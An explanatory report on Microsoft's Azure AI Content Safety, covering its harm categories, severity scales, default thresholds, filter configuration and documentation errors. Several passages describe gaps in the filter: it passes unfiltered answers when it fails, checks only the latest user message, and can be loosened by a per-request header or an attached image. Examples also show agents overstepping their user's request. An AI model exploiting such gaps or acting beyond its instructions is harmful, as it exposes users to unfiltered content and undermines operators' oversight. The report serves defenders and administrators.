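# Microsoft's Harm Categories and Severity Levels in Azure AI Content Safety

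## What the service does and why Microsoft grades harm

Azure AI Content Safety is a Microsoft cloud service that detects harmful text and images. A company that runs a forum, a game or an AI assistant sends content to the service, which returns a severity score for each of four harm categories: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. For text, the score can run from 0, which means harmless, to 7. The company then decides whether to publish the content, hide it, pass it to a human moderator or ignore the score. The same technology powers the content filter that Microsoft builds into Azure OpenAI, its offering of OpenAI's models. That filter blocks content automatically.

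When Microsoft launched the service, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) demonstrated it with a single request. The test sentence began in English, ended in French, and described twisting a man's arm and punching him until he passed out. The service returned 4 for violence and 0 for everything else. Zarfati had set the limit for violence at "low", and a 4 counts as "medium", so the sentence failed the check. It would have passed if the limit had been "high".

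The score comes from a classifier, a trained model that assigns content to a category and a severity level. One text can fall into several categories. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, a page of the service's documentation, gives the example of a passage that counts as both sexual and violent. The limit that Zarfati set is a threshold, the lowest severity level at which a filter acts. A content filter can check both the prompt, which is the text sent to a language model, and the completion, which is the text the model returns. The developer receives the outcome as an annotation, an entry in the response that gives the category, the severity and whether the filter acted. The response includes annotations even when the filter lets the text through.

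Classifiers sometimes flag harmless content (a false positive) or miss harmful content (a false negative). Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, a guide to the service's uses and limits, gives an example of each. Rating "you are a good person" as hate at severity 4 is a false positive. Rating "you are an idiot" 0 is a false negative, because the correct score in the example is 2. Even a correct score can lead to an unwanted result. Microsoft's default filter for text models in its catalogue acts only at medium severity and above, so it lets through an insult correctly scored 2. A primary school might well object to that, but the remedy is a lower threshold, because the classifier has made no error.

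### From Content Moderator to Foundry Safety

Microsoft's earlier moderation service was Azure Content Moderator. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service used binary classification for each type of content, such as profanity or adult material, while the new one uses several severity levels.

For text, Content Moderator returned both a true-or-false flag that recommended human review and three scores between 0 and 1. According to Microsoft's *Learn text moderation concepts*, the first score covered sexually explicit or adult language, and the feature worked only in English. The other two covered suggestive language and offensive language. All three scores measured likelihood. According to Microsoft's *Overview of text moderation*, a higher score meant that the category was more likely to apply. A 0.99 for offensive language therefore meant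 that the model rated the text as almost certain to be offensive, but it didn't measure how offensive the text was, so a mild insult and a call for violence could both score 0.99.

The graded scheme first appeared under the old product's name. Microsoft's *Content Moderator Client*, the reference page for a preview version of the programming interface dated 30 December 2022, already has the four categories. Each comes with a "risk level" from 0 to 7 for how bad the content was and a separate score for how confident the model was. The sample response that Zarfati printed the following May has only the risk level, so a customer could not tell from it how confident the model was in its rating.

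Microsoft introduced the system to customers as part of Azure OpenAI, according to its October 2023 feature article *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*. The company also used it in its own AI products, including Bing and GitHub Copilot. The separate service entered public preview on 23 May 2023, at 75 cents per thousand text records and $1.50 per thousand images, and became generally available on 17 October 2023. With the separate service, customers could check the output of other companies' models as well as users' own posts, which they had previously checked with Content Moderator. Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027.

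Microsoft kept the same four harm categories in the year after general availability but added other features to the service. *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* lists these additions, which include detectors for attempts to make a model break its rules, for copyrighted text, and for statements that a model's source material does not support.

Microsoft has renamed both the service and the platform it belongs to. The platform, which is used to build AI applications, started as Azure AI Studio in November 2023, became Azure AI Foundry a year later and has been Microsoft Foundry since November 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, called the latest change one more in a long line of renamings that confuse customers. An earlier copy of Microsoft's product page for Content Safety is headed *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*, and the current heading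 is "Foundry Safety". In *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, a post of 18 November 2026, Microsoft uses "Foundry Safety" for a group of tools that includes policy controls for AI agents, simulated attacks and a compliance dashboard as well as the classifiers. Much of the technical documentation still uses the name Azure AI Content Safety.

Customers of Foundry now set up the content filter as part of a "guardrail", which Microsoft defines as a named collection of controls, each specifying a risk, where to check for it and what to do if it is found. In *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety...*, a customer, Jonathan (2026), asked on Microsoft's help forum whether guardrails and Content Safety were the same thing. A Microsoft moderator replied that Content Safety handles detection and guardrails handle enforcement. A developer who calls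 Content Safety directly has to write the code that decides when to check and how to respond. With a guardrail, Foundry checks the traffic to and from the model and applies the customer's settings.

### Microsoft's case for grades

Microsoft defines severity as "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". The older service scored likelihood instead, and Microsoft gives two reasons for measuring severity.

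Microsoft grades harm partly because its customers have different policies. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for foundational technologies at Microsoft in 2023, said that a gaming platform would probably set different standards for violent language from those of a classroom. Within gaming, the *Transparency Note* suggests a lower threshold for children's games than for games that only adults can buy. A yes/no classifier applies the cutoff chosen by whoever trained it to every customer, while grades let each customer choose its own. Customers also set a separate threshold for each category, so the maker of a war game can let players talk about shooting each other and still block fairly mild hate speech.

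The other reason is to reduce the workload of human moderators. Microsoft's *AI-powered content safety*, a sales brochure from 2023, describes how a platform might use the scores. Software blocks high-risk content and approves low-risk content without human review. Medium-risk content goes to a moderator, in an order that depends on the level of risk, the topic and the user's reputation. With only a yes/no label, the moderator would have no risk level to sort by. The brochure also discusses the cost of human review and its psychological toll on moderators. Microsoft's launch notice, *Public Preview* (2023), likewise says that severity scores let businesses "limit and prioritize" what moderators see. The argument is sensible, but it comes from the vendor, and neither document gives a figure for how much work the scores save.

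The moderator argument suits a social network, where a post can wait in a queue, but it applies much less to a chatbot, where users expect an answer in seconds and no moderator is available to review each prompt. In a chatbot, the grades mainly serve to set the threshold. Microsoft advises in the *Transparency Note* that the service be used to support human judgment "rather than fully automating a process", which is hard to reconcile with an automatic filter on a language model unless somebody reviews the refusals afterwards.

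A customer can choose the severity threshold, but Microsoft fixes the order of the levels. A customer who thinks that some level 3 content is worse than some level 4 content can't set a threshold that blocks the first without also blocking the second. For needs outside the scheme, Microsoft offers custom categories, which a customer defines and trains with its own examples.

Microsoft featured South Australia's Department for Education as a customer when Content Safety became generally available. The department wanted to give pupils a chatbot, EdChat, for research on subjects from cell division to the plot of *Of Mice and Men*. Simon Chapman, its director of digital architecture, worried about what a model trained on the unfiltered internet might produce, and said that the public chatbots had "no guardrails around how students might interact with it". Nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers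 at eight secondary schools took part in the pilot in 2023. Content Safety, which Chapman called "a must-have", blocked inappropriate questions and filtered out harmful answers.

EdChat shows why a customer might want the service, but it is weak evidence that the classifiers work. Microsoft published the story while the department was still evaluating the pilot, and did not report how much the filter had blocked, rightly or wrongly. It also did not say which thresholds the department had chosen, although the article is about how adjustable they are.

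### Why these four categories

Microsoft does not appear to have published a reason for choosing hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as its categories. The documentation only defines the four, and the launch posts only list them. The brochure names hate speech, bullying and child sexual abuse material as growing problems for online platforms. All of these fall within the four categories, but Microsoft does not say this is why it chose them.

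The categories are narrower than some of Microsoft's descriptions of the product. *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety* (Han, 2023) lists profanity first among the things the service finds, but profanity has no category of its own. The *Transparency Note* suggests that shops use the service to screen for fake reviews and that news sites use it against misinformation. None of the four category definitions covers fake reviews, which are usually polite, so a customer who wants to catch them would need a custom category or another tool.

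### Two defining documents and eight languages

Two pages of Microsoft's documentation define the scheme, each for a different group of readers. *Harm categories*, the Content Safety page, is for developers who call the service directly. It describes a full scale of eight levels for text, from 0 to 7. Developers can also ask for a trimmed scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, in which each value covers two neighbouring levels, so a 5 on the full scale becomes a 4 and a 7 becomes a 6. Only the trimmed scale is available for images without text. Han presented the trimmed scale as suited to quick testing and the full scale as suited to advanced analysis.

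On the other page, written for people who configure guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft uses words instead of numbers and grades both text and images as safe, low, medium or high. The *Transparency Note* equates 0 with safe, 2 with low, 4 with medium and 6 with high. A developer using the full scale can allow level 4 and block level 5, while a guardrail treats both as medium. Both pages also list Task Adherence alongside the four harm categories. It checks whether an AI agent is following its user's instructions, and neither page gives it severity levels.

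Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for the four categories in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Its notice about the retirement of Content Moderator says that the new service "supports more than 100 languages", and Zarfati wrote that the model had been trained on more than 100, but listed the same eight as the ones it was designed to support. The larger figure seems to mean that the classifier will return a score for text in those languages. Microsoft warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary outside the eight, which do not include Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Russian, and tells customers to run their own tests.

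## The four categories and their severity levels

The four harm categories sort content by subject, and much of what falls under them is harmless. The severity level separates this harmless content from content a customer might want to block. Microsoft's first example in its table for hate is "I hate cats", and its first example for sexual content is a complaint that a sports bra and yoga pants were too tight, both at level 0.

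### What each category covers

Hate and fairness covers content that attacks a person or group, or uses discriminatory language about them, because of attributes such as race or religion. Microsoft's guardrail page also lists ethnicity, nationality, gender identity and expression, sexual orientation, appearance, body size and disability, along with harassment and bullying. A November 2024 copy of the *Transparency Note* includes immigration status too. Neither list includes age, but Microsoft does not present the lists as complete, and one of its examples of medium-severity hate is a claim that employers should not hire old people, especially for work with computers.

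The sexual category covers language about anatomy, romantic relationships and sexual acts, including assault. Microsoft lists nudity, pornography, prostitution, and the abuse and grooming of children among its topics. The list also includes "vulgar content", the closest the scheme has to a category for profanity.

Violence covers physical actions meant to hurt, damage or kill "someone or something", so it includes damage to property. The category also covers weapons, stalking, intimidation and violent extremism. Self-harm covers actions people take to injure their own bodies or kill themselves. Microsoft also includes eating disorders and bullying in this category.

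Bullying comes under hate, violence and self-harm. A message that mocks someone's weight and urges them to stop eating could count as both hate and self-harm. The sample response in Microsoft's *Text Operations*, an API reference page, shows that the service gives each category its own severity and returns no overall score. A text that scores 2 in all four categories will therefore pass a filter that acts at 4.

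### What a severity level measures

Azure's severity levels rate consequences rather than the classifier's confidence, so developers who have used OpenAI's own moderation service can easily misread them. In *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, Jimstacy2 (2024) asked on Microsoft's help forum how to convert OpenAI's scores into Azure's low, medium and high. A Microsoft employee replied that no direct conversion exists. OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1 and express the model's confidence that a text breaks OpenAI's policy.

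The employee nevertheless offered a rough conversion, and advised testing it before relying on it: up to 0.3 is safe or low, 0.3 to 0.7 is medium, and anything above that is high. This is a poor guide because a mild insult detected with near-certain confidence would be rated high, while a veiled threat detected with a confidence of 0.5 would be rated medium.

Microsoft's definitions mostly describe the content itself, such as how graphic it is or whether it endorses harm. Among the text levels, only level 0 refers to an audience, covering content suitable for everyone, "including children". Microsoft does not explain whose consequences count or how it weighs them.

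### Which scale the service returns

Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether developers get the full scale or the trimmed one by default for text. The *Harm categories* page says that the classifier works on the full scale and can return the trimmed one "if the user specifies", which suggests that the full scale is the default. But according to the interface reference, the service returns the trimmed scale of four levels unless the request sets "outputType" to "EightSeverityLevels". The reference is the better authority because it documents the exact settings the software accepts.

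A developer who relies on the other page could let harmful content through. For example, if the developer wants to block level 5 and above but does not ask for eight levels, the service rounds a level 5 text down to 4, and the developer's code lets it pass.

Images alone get only the trimmed values, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about images with accompanying text. According to the *Harm categories* page, these get the full scale, with the trimmed one as an option. However, Shao (2024), in *Multimodal Public Preview Blog*, wrote at launch that the multimodal feature returned 0, 2, 4 or 6. A June 2026 copy of the feature's quickstart guide lists no option for choosing a scale, so developers should probably expect those four values.

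### From safe to high in text

This table condenses Microsoft's eight-level and four-level definitions of text severity.

| Category | Safe (0–1) | Low (2–3) | Medium (4–5) | High (6–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Neutral mentions, as in news or statistics | Stereotypes; general insults; slurs quoted in research or dictionaries | Insults against an identity group; dehumanising language; denial of historical atrocities | Calls for violence against a group; praise of genocide; extremist recruitment |
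| Sexual | Neutral mentions, as in medicine or family life | Sex scenes in fiction without much graphic detail; diagnoses; accounts of sexual problems or trauma | Explicit accounts of arousal; sexual fantasies; advertisements for sex toys | Detailed sexual activity; rape and other abuse; solicitation; anything sexual involving children |
| Violence | Neutral mentions, as in hunting or technical details of guns | Violence in fiction; personal experiences; opinions about violence | Threats; moderate gore; blaming of victims; instructions for hurting someone | Extremist propaganda; attack planning; extreme gore |
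| Self-harm | Statistics; medical information; first aid | Suicide in fiction; personal experiences; requests for professional help; extreme dieting | Mockery of victims; wishes to self-harm; advice or encouragement to self-harm | Instructions for suicide; glorification of suicide |

Microsoft usually rates a text as safe when its context is neutral and informative. Its examples include education, the media, official statistics and medicine. It rates a remark that fewer young adults are having sex than in earlier generations as level 1, for instance. "History" is also on its list of safe contexts, but Microsoft rates references to the Holocaust as medium violence even when the text does not endorse it.

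Fictional texts and accounts of personal experience tend to receive a low severity rating if they are not too graphic. More detail raises the level. In the violence category, level 2 covers content that is "not extremely graphic", level 3 allows "some graphic content", level 4 includes "medium gore", and level 6 includes "high gore".

Graphic detail matters much less for hate, where severity depends mainly on the target. "I hate you" is level 2, while "All [identity group] are ugly" is level 4, although the first is arguably angrier. Level 6 includes calls for action against a group.

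The writer's attitude also affects the score. Microsoft puts the opinion "Some people just need to be slapped" at level 3 for violence. A claim that abuse victims deserve the abuse is level 4, content that aims to further violence is level 5, and content that glorifies extreme violence is level 7.

Instructions for causing harm generally score at least medium, but Microsoft's guardrail page lists instructions for "drastic and unhealthy weight loss" as low, a level the default filter does not act on. A customer whose users include teenagers might want a lower threshold for self-harm for that reason alone.

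The level 2 definition for hate seems out of place because it covers "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups, so a text that defends a minority can score higher than a neutral one. Microsoft may have had flattering stereotypes in mind, since its definition of low-severity hate in images mentions "false positive sentiments". Its level 2 example, "I hate you", doesn't clarify the definition because it neither praises nor protects anyone.

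### Self-harm from level 0 to level 5

Some of the distinctions in the self-harm category are subtle. At level 0, the language is only figurative. In Microsoft's example, the speaker thanks someone for their hard work and tells them there is no need to "keep killing yourself over this project".

Level 1 is for terms used in a general sense that could mean something else in a different context. The example is a health statement that bingeing and purging may be a warning sign in people with a history of extreme weight loss. On the trimmed scale, both this example and the figure of speech become 0.

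The example for level 2 is "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair." The act is severe, but it comes from a Greek tragedy and the sentence describes it in little detail.

The level 3 example is a message from someone whose friend died by suicide the month before. The writer describes self-loathing and thoughts of self-harm, and asks for advice. On the trimmed scale, this message gets a 2, the same as the sentence about Oedipus.

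That makes sense if severity measures the consequences of showing a text to other people, but it is a poor measure of the danger to the person who wrote it. So a developer who wants to offer help to users in distress can't wait for a high score. An application could also flag low scores in this category, but it would then flag pupils asking about Sophocles too, so it would need another check.

Level 4 covers mockery of people who have died by suicide or harmed themselves, as well as "fantasies or wishes of self-harm", which are very close to level 3 content. A message about having thoughts of self-harm may score 3, while one about wanting to act on them may score 4. The default filter would block only the second.

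Level 5 covers content that promotes self-harm, gives direct instructions for it, or bullies a victim. Microsoft's example is an abusive message telling someone they are worthless and should kill themselves. Level 6 covers detailed instructions for suicide, and level 7 covers content that glorifies it. Some customers would consider instructions more dangerous than praise, but the order makes no difference on the trimmed scale, where both levels become 6.

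### Images, and images with text

Microsoft's image definitions rely mainly on what is visible, because a photograph can't easily convey an argument for violence or instructions for committing it. For violence and self-harm, the main marker is gore. Toy guns, kitchen knives, surgical treatment and hunting are rated safe. Real guns on display, bullfights and animated weapons are low. An autopsy, a slaughterhouse or a gun in use against a target is medium, and "high gore" is high. A rope is safe unless it forms a noose, which makes it low. In the self-harm category, a parachute jump is safe and scars are low.

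In the hate category, an image's severity depends mainly on its symbols and how it presents them. Microsoft lists the Union Jack as safe, Nazi symbolism as low, the Nazi flag as medium and glorified Nazi symbolism as high. The Confederate flag appears at the low, medium and high levels, so its rating has to depend on the rest of the image. In the violence category, an image of an Islamic State or al-Qaeda flag is low, but an image of a killing by a group identified by such a flag is high.

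Artistic context lowers severity less for images than for text. Microsoft rates a written sex scene as low severity when the context is "fictional and artistic." Images of nudity in artwork can also be low, but images of sex in artwork are high, the same level as hard-core pornography. A museum that used the service to check its online collection might have to review some of its paintings by hand.

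Microsoft has a third set of definitions for images with text, because an image and text that are harmless separately can be harmful together. One example combines an ordinary photograph of a person with Parkinson's disease and a joke about someone who "Friended and Unfriended" the writer 45 times in 15 seconds. Together they mock a disability, and Microsoft rates the combination as medium severity.

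The feature analyses the image, any writing in it and any accompanying text in a single request. According to Microsoft's quickstart guide, it reads up to 1,000 characters from the image and accepts up to 1,000 more as separate text. The sample request in the June 2026 copy of the guide still uses a preview version of the interface.

### How the definitions have changed

Since 2022, Microsoft has changed how many levels the service reports and what kinds of content it covers, but the definitions of the text levels have been stable since at least September 2024.

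The scheme already had eight levels in December 2022, when it was still named Content Moderator. By the following spring, Microsoft had cut the output to four levels. *Content Safety Service*, its interface reference for the preview version of 30 April 2023, lists 0, 2, 4 and 6 as the only possible values.

Microsoft brought back the eight levels as an option when the service became generally available. The edition of its *Content Safety Service* for the 1 October 2023 version describes both scales, with four levels as the default. Developers could easily have missed the new option because Microsoft's migration guide, *Migrate from Azure AI Content Safety public preview to GA*, lists renamed fields and new response formats but does not mention it.

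Microsoft added the definitions for images with text later. A September 2024 copy of its definitions page, *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, has tables only for text and for images. Shao announced the preview of the feature for images with text on 24 September that year and listed all four categories. Two months later, the *Transparency Note* still described the feature as checking only for hate.

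Microsoft last updated the definitions page on 21 November 2025, and a copy from June 2026 shows the same date. The general description and example for each of the 32 text levels, eight per category, match those in the September 2024 copy, including the ill-fitting example "I hate you".

The scores could change even if the definitions stay the same, because Microsoft could retrain the classifier without rewriting the page. A customer who needs consistent results would have to send the same test texts to the service from time to time.

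### Task Adherence

By November 2025 Microsoft had also added a fifth row, Task Adherence, to its table of harm categories, though the sentence above the table still reads "four distinct categories of objectionable content". *Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, had announced the feature on 1 October as "coming soon to public preview".

In one of Microsoft's examples of what the feature should catch, a user asks to see recent calendar events and an AI agent prepares to delete them. In another, an employee asks how much annual leave is left and the agent prepares to apply for leave. Neither exchange contains anything hateful, sexual or violent for a classifier of the four harm categories to flag.

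A developer using Task Adherence sends it the agent's messages and a description of the tools the agent can use. Unlike the harm categories, it returns true or false instead of a severity level, with a reason if it detects a risk, according to Microsoft's quickstart guide. A customer therefore can't set it to allow minor departures from the user's instructions and block serious ones. Microsoft has tested the feature only in English.

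## How a severity score becomes a blocked request

The content filter on an Azure OpenAI model checks the prompt and the completion separately. It blocks either one if its severity in any of the four harm categories is at or above that category's threshold.

### The path of one request

If the prompt reaches a threshold, the whole request fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the developer's software receives HTTP error 400, a standard web code for a request that a server won't process, with the label "content_filter". The error can show which category was responsible. The October 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering* has a sample error for a prompt that the classifiers rated high for hate and self-harm, medium for violence and safe for sexual content. A developer could use this detail to show a helpline number to someone whose prompt triggered the self-harm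 filter.

If the prompt passes but the filter blocks the completion, the service still returns code 200, which means success. It leaves out the text and sets the "finish_reason" field to "content_filter". That field normally reads "stop" if the model finished its answer or "length" if it reached the token limit. An application that checks only for error codes would show the user an empty reply. In rare cases, the service returns part of a long response. If a developer requests several completions at once, the filter checks each one separately, so one may be missing while the others arrive intact.

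Customers pay for blocked requests. In October 2024, Microsoft charged for both the prompt and the completion even when the filter had blocked the prompt, and explained that the filter runs asynchronously. This suggests that the model starts generating a completion before the filter has finished checking the prompt.

The annotations give severity in words, from safe to high, with separate entries for the prompt and the completion, as the sample response in Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* shows. A customer with a medium threshold can use them to count the low-severity prompts that get through and read some of those prompts before deciding whether to tighten the filter. The interface has included annotations since a June 2023 preview version.

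The filter can fail without stopping the request, which developers might not expect. Microsoft documented this behaviour in 2024, and it is still in the 2026 documentation. If the filter is down or takes too long, the user gets an unfiltered answer with the usual success code, according to the April 2026 copy of the overview. The only sign is an error entry among the annotations with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. In the 2024 example, this entry is in a field called "content_filter_result", but in the 2026 example the name ends in "results", so developers who copied the older code should make sure that it still works.

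This design keeps chatbots running when the filter fails. A bank's help desk might prefer that, but a primary school would probably rather have no answer than an unchecked one. The school's developer would have to write code to withhold the answer.

The other behaviour, which Microsoft still describes in a configuration guide from May 2026, is that the prompt check for the four harm categories covers only the latest user message. A chat request usually also contains the rest of the conversation so far and the developer's instructions to the model. The filter will normally have checked the earlier messages when they were new, but each one separately. A request that is harmful only when two messages are read together could therefore get past the prompt check, leaving the completion check to catch the result.

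Developers can also mark documents within a prompt, such as emails or web pages for the model to read. Microsoft offers checks for hidden instructions in marked documents and for whether the model's answer agrees with them, but it doesn't list a check for the four harm categories.

### Streaming

Many chatbots show an answer while the model is still generating it. By default, the service holds the text back briefly, checks it and releases it in chunks. If a chunk's severity score reaches a threshold, the stream stops, and the user sees only the beginning of the answer.

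Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter, which releases each piece of text immediately and checks it afterwards. Text appears more smoothly, but users may see harmful content before the filter flags it. In 2024 Microsoft guaranteed a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is a fairly long paragraph. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to supply them before the copyright filter stops it. The classifiers for the four harm categories rated the same text safe. Microsoft recommended that developers read the annotations as the text streams and remove harmful text from the screen.

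In October 2024, only customers with approval for modified content filters could use the asynchronous filter. By December 2025, Microsoft's *Configure content filters* listed a streaming mode among the ordinary output settings and didn't mention approval.

### The default thresholds

In 2026 the default threshold is medium for all four harm categories, on both prompts and completions. Microsoft lists this default for text, vision, image-generation and audio models. It was already the general default in February 2025, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*.

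The filter blocks content at or above the threshold, so Microsoft's description of it as blocking content that "exceeds" the threshold is slightly wrong. The documentation is also unclear about which audio models are exempt. The list of defaults exempts only Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, while the overview exempts "audio models such as Whisper". Anyone building a voice assistant should therefore test whether the filter is working.

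Two messages about self-harm illustrate what each setting does. The bereaved friend's request for advice scores 3 (low), and a message expressing a wish to act on thoughts of self-harm scores 4 (medium).

| Setting | Message that scores 3 | Message that scores 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium (default) | Passes | Blocked |
| High | Passes | Passes |
| Annotate only | Passes, annotated as low | Passes, annotated as medium |
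| No filter | Passes | Passes |

If these messages are prompts, a low threshold means that both writers get an error when they ask for help. A counselling service might therefore choose a high threshold for prompts, so that the model can respond to people in distress, and a low one for completions, to keep the model's own answers within strict limits. But the high threshold also lets through level 5 content, such as abusive messages that urge someone to kill themselves, and the low threshold could block a sympathetic reply that discusses the user's feelings in any detail.

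### Different defaults in other products

Microsoft uses a stricter default for some image models. Its *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists a default of medium for text models and low for image models in the model catalogue's serverless deployments, which run on machines that Microsoft manages. The low setting would block pictures of bullfights and nudes in paintings. The default for Azure OpenAI's image-generation models is medium.

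Customers can switch off the filter for a serverless deployment with a toggle, and the instructions don't mention needing approval. The filter works only through the Model Inference API, so a developer who reaches the same model another way gets no filtering unless they add Content Safety separately.

The Windows AI APIs, which let apps use generative models such as Microsoft's Phi Silica, base their moderation on the same four categories but offer only two settings. Medium, the default, allows content at severity levels 0 to 3, and low allows only levels 0 and 1. There is no high setting, so an app can't choose to let medium-severity content through.

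The Windows documentation contradicts itself about level 3. Microsoft writes that the medium setting returns level 3 content, but also that the interfaces block everything from level 3 up, so the request for advice in the example above might pass or be blocked. The sample code sets the limit for sexual content to "High", which Microsoft describes as unavailable. The name of the setting, "PromptMaxAllowedSeverityLevel", is also misleading, because a maximum of "low" sounds as if it allows low-severity content, but it blocks levels 2 and 3.

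Developers who build on Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software, are also limited to low or medium. Microsoft's *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"* recommends low, which is one step stricter than the Azure OpenAI default.

### What any customer can change

Any Azure OpenAI customer can set the threshold to low, medium or high for each category, with separate values for prompts and completions, making eight settings in all. The customer saves these as a named configuration and applies it to one or more deployments, which are the copies of a model that its applications use. Customers can't edit Microsoft's default configuration, so they have to create a new one to use different thresholds.

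Customers can also use blocklists to ban specific words from prompts, responses or both. Microsoft supplies a ready-made list for profanity, which partly makes up for the lack of a profanity category. Customers can turn the detectors for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and copyrighted text on or off, but some must be on for Microsoft's promise of legal protection against copyright claims to apply. Customers who call Content Safety directly can also train custom categories.

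Whether customers could change the filters once depended on the model. In October 2024, they couldn't change them on o1-preview and o1-mini, then OpenAI's new reasoning models. By February 2025, Microsoft had made the filters configurable for all Azure OpenAI models.

In 2025 Microsoft also added instructions for choosing a configuration for each request. The developer puts the configuration's name in the "x-policy-id" header, and that configuration replaces the deployment's usual one for that call. With a single deployment, a homework app could apply low thresholds to young children and medium thresholds to teenagers. If the developer mistypes the name, the request fails with an error.

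The header doesn't work when a user sends an image in a chat. The default guardrail applies instead, so a child in the homework app could get a looser filter just by attaching a photo. Until Microsoft changes this, a separate deployment with strict settings would be safer for the younger group.

### The reversed labels

Microsoft's documentation has the strictness of the thresholds backwards in several places. On the severity page for guardrails, Microsoft correctly explains that the "low" setting flags content of low severity and higher, while "high" flags only the most severe content. Low therefore blocks the most, but Microsoft calls it the "least restrictive setting" and calls high the "most restrictive setting". A school that trusted these labels and chose high would let through everything that Microsoft rates as medium, including threats and moderate gore.

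The same mistake appears in Microsoft's overview of guardrails. In its configuration guide of May 2026, Microsoft also advises customers to "start restrictive, then relax" by setting higher thresholds first and then lowering them. Customers who do this will start with a permissive filter and make it stricter.

The most likely cause is that Microsoft uses "high" in two senses. An unofficial guide, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, lists the Foundry portal's options as "High blocking", "Medium blocking" and "Lowest blocking". These labels describe how much the filter blocks, so "High blocking" corresponds to a low severity threshold.

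The two meanings had already caused trouble in 2025. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, described spending four hours with Azure support over wrongly blocked content. Support staff recommended the high setting because they believed it would let more severe content through, as the documentation then indicated. When Kumar tried it in the portal, the filter blocked more, and the low setting let more through. This was one customer's test, but the result fits the portal labels.

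The error was still on the severity page on 13 June 2026, and Microsoft may have corrected it since. Customers can check their own settings by sending a mild insult such as "I hate you", which Microsoft rates as low. If the filter blocks it, the strictest setting is probably on.

### Who can turn the filter off

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the harm filters on Azure OpenAI models, partly or fully, or to use the "annotate only" setting, under which the classifiers still rate the text but nothing gets blocked. Microsoft calls this approval modified content filters or, in newer documentation, modified guardrails. Government customers apply through a separate form.

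Few customers can apply. By February 2025 Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers", broadly those who work with a Microsoft account team, and said that other customers could not become managed customers at that time. The notice was still in place in December 2025. In May 2026 Microsoft still allowed only managed customers with approval to delete certain controls. Everyone else can replace the settings for the four categories but can't remove them.

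The five basic settings and the approval rule stayed the same from October 2024 to December 2025. A new company that wants an Azure OpenAI model to summarise graphic police reports can raise its thresholds to high, but no further. The filter may still block the worst reports, which are probably the ones staff would most like a machine to read. The company could instead use a serverless model from the catalogue with the filter off, but it would have to give up OpenAI's models.

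### Agents and their tools

An AI agent might search a database, read a web page or send an email, and harmful content could enter or leave at any of these steps. Microsoft therefore introduced checks on tool calls (the action and data an agent proposes to send to a tool) and tool responses (what the tool sends back) as a public preview in late 2025. A guardrail can now check for harm at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output.

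Microsoft estimates that each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that calls one tool and has all four checks would take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds longer to answer. An agent that calls ten tools could take around one to two seconds longer if the checks run one after another.

An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model. If the developer gives the agent a guardrail, it completely replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence setting is high, while the agent's is low for input and output, with no violence checks on tools. Only the agent's settings apply, so violent content can pass to and from its tools unchecked. The same page reverses the strictness labels, which makes the example harder to follow.

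Agents also have fewer options than models. Customers can't set an agent's controls to "annotate only", even if they have approval, because every control on an agent has to block as well as annotate. The guardrails cover only agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. Microsoft also has a guided set-up in preview that selects controls based on the developer's answers to a few questions about the agent's users, data and tools.

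### Rules for a whole organisation

A large company may have dozens of teams, each with its own thresholds. Administrators can set minimum requirements for all of them through Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for enforcing rules across a customer's cloud resources. By May 2026 Microsoft had published instructions for creating such a policy for guardrails. Administrators select the required controls and apply them to a subscription (a customer's account for Azure services) or a smaller group of resources. They can exempt individual deployments, so a hospital could require a medium threshold everywhere except in a research project on violent injuries.

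Azure then scans the deployments and reports which ones meet the requirements, although the first results may take some time to appear. Microsoft notes that most users don't have permission to create these policies. This restriction is useful because a team under pressure to reduce complaints about blocked prompts can't rewrite the company's rules.

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft announced a Compliance view that combines these results with security and data-protection findings. Administrators can use it to find the deployments or agents that break a rule, and developers can check which rule a particular agent fails. The rules can cover harmful-content filtering, protection against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and custom controls. Microsoft said in a companion post that it wants a central team to be able to define requirements once and apply them across subscriptions and projects.

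The per-request header could be a weak point. The guardrail policies of May 2026 check each deployment's settings, but a developer can use the header to replace those settings for a single call. A deployment might therefore pass the check while an application sends requests under a looser configuration. Companies that rely on these policies should test for this or search their developers' code for the header.

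## Evidence of blocking too much and too little

A filter with sensible settings can still block harmless text or pass harmful text, either because the customer disagrees with how Microsoft defines a severity level or because the classifier misapplies the definition. Retraining can fix only the second problem, because a classifier that applied a disputed definition perfectly would still return results the customer objects to.

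### Disputed definitions

Microsoft lists history as a safe context for violence but rates references to the Holocaust, known mass shootings and terrorist attacks as medium severity, even when the text doesn't endorse them. A pupil who asks a chatbot when Auschwitz was liberated could therefore get either an answer or an error under the default filter, and both results would fit Microsoft's definitions.

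A school could raise its violence threshold to high to allow more material for history lessons and still block Holocaust denial, which Microsoft rates as medium hate. But the higher threshold would also let through threats, which few schools would accept.

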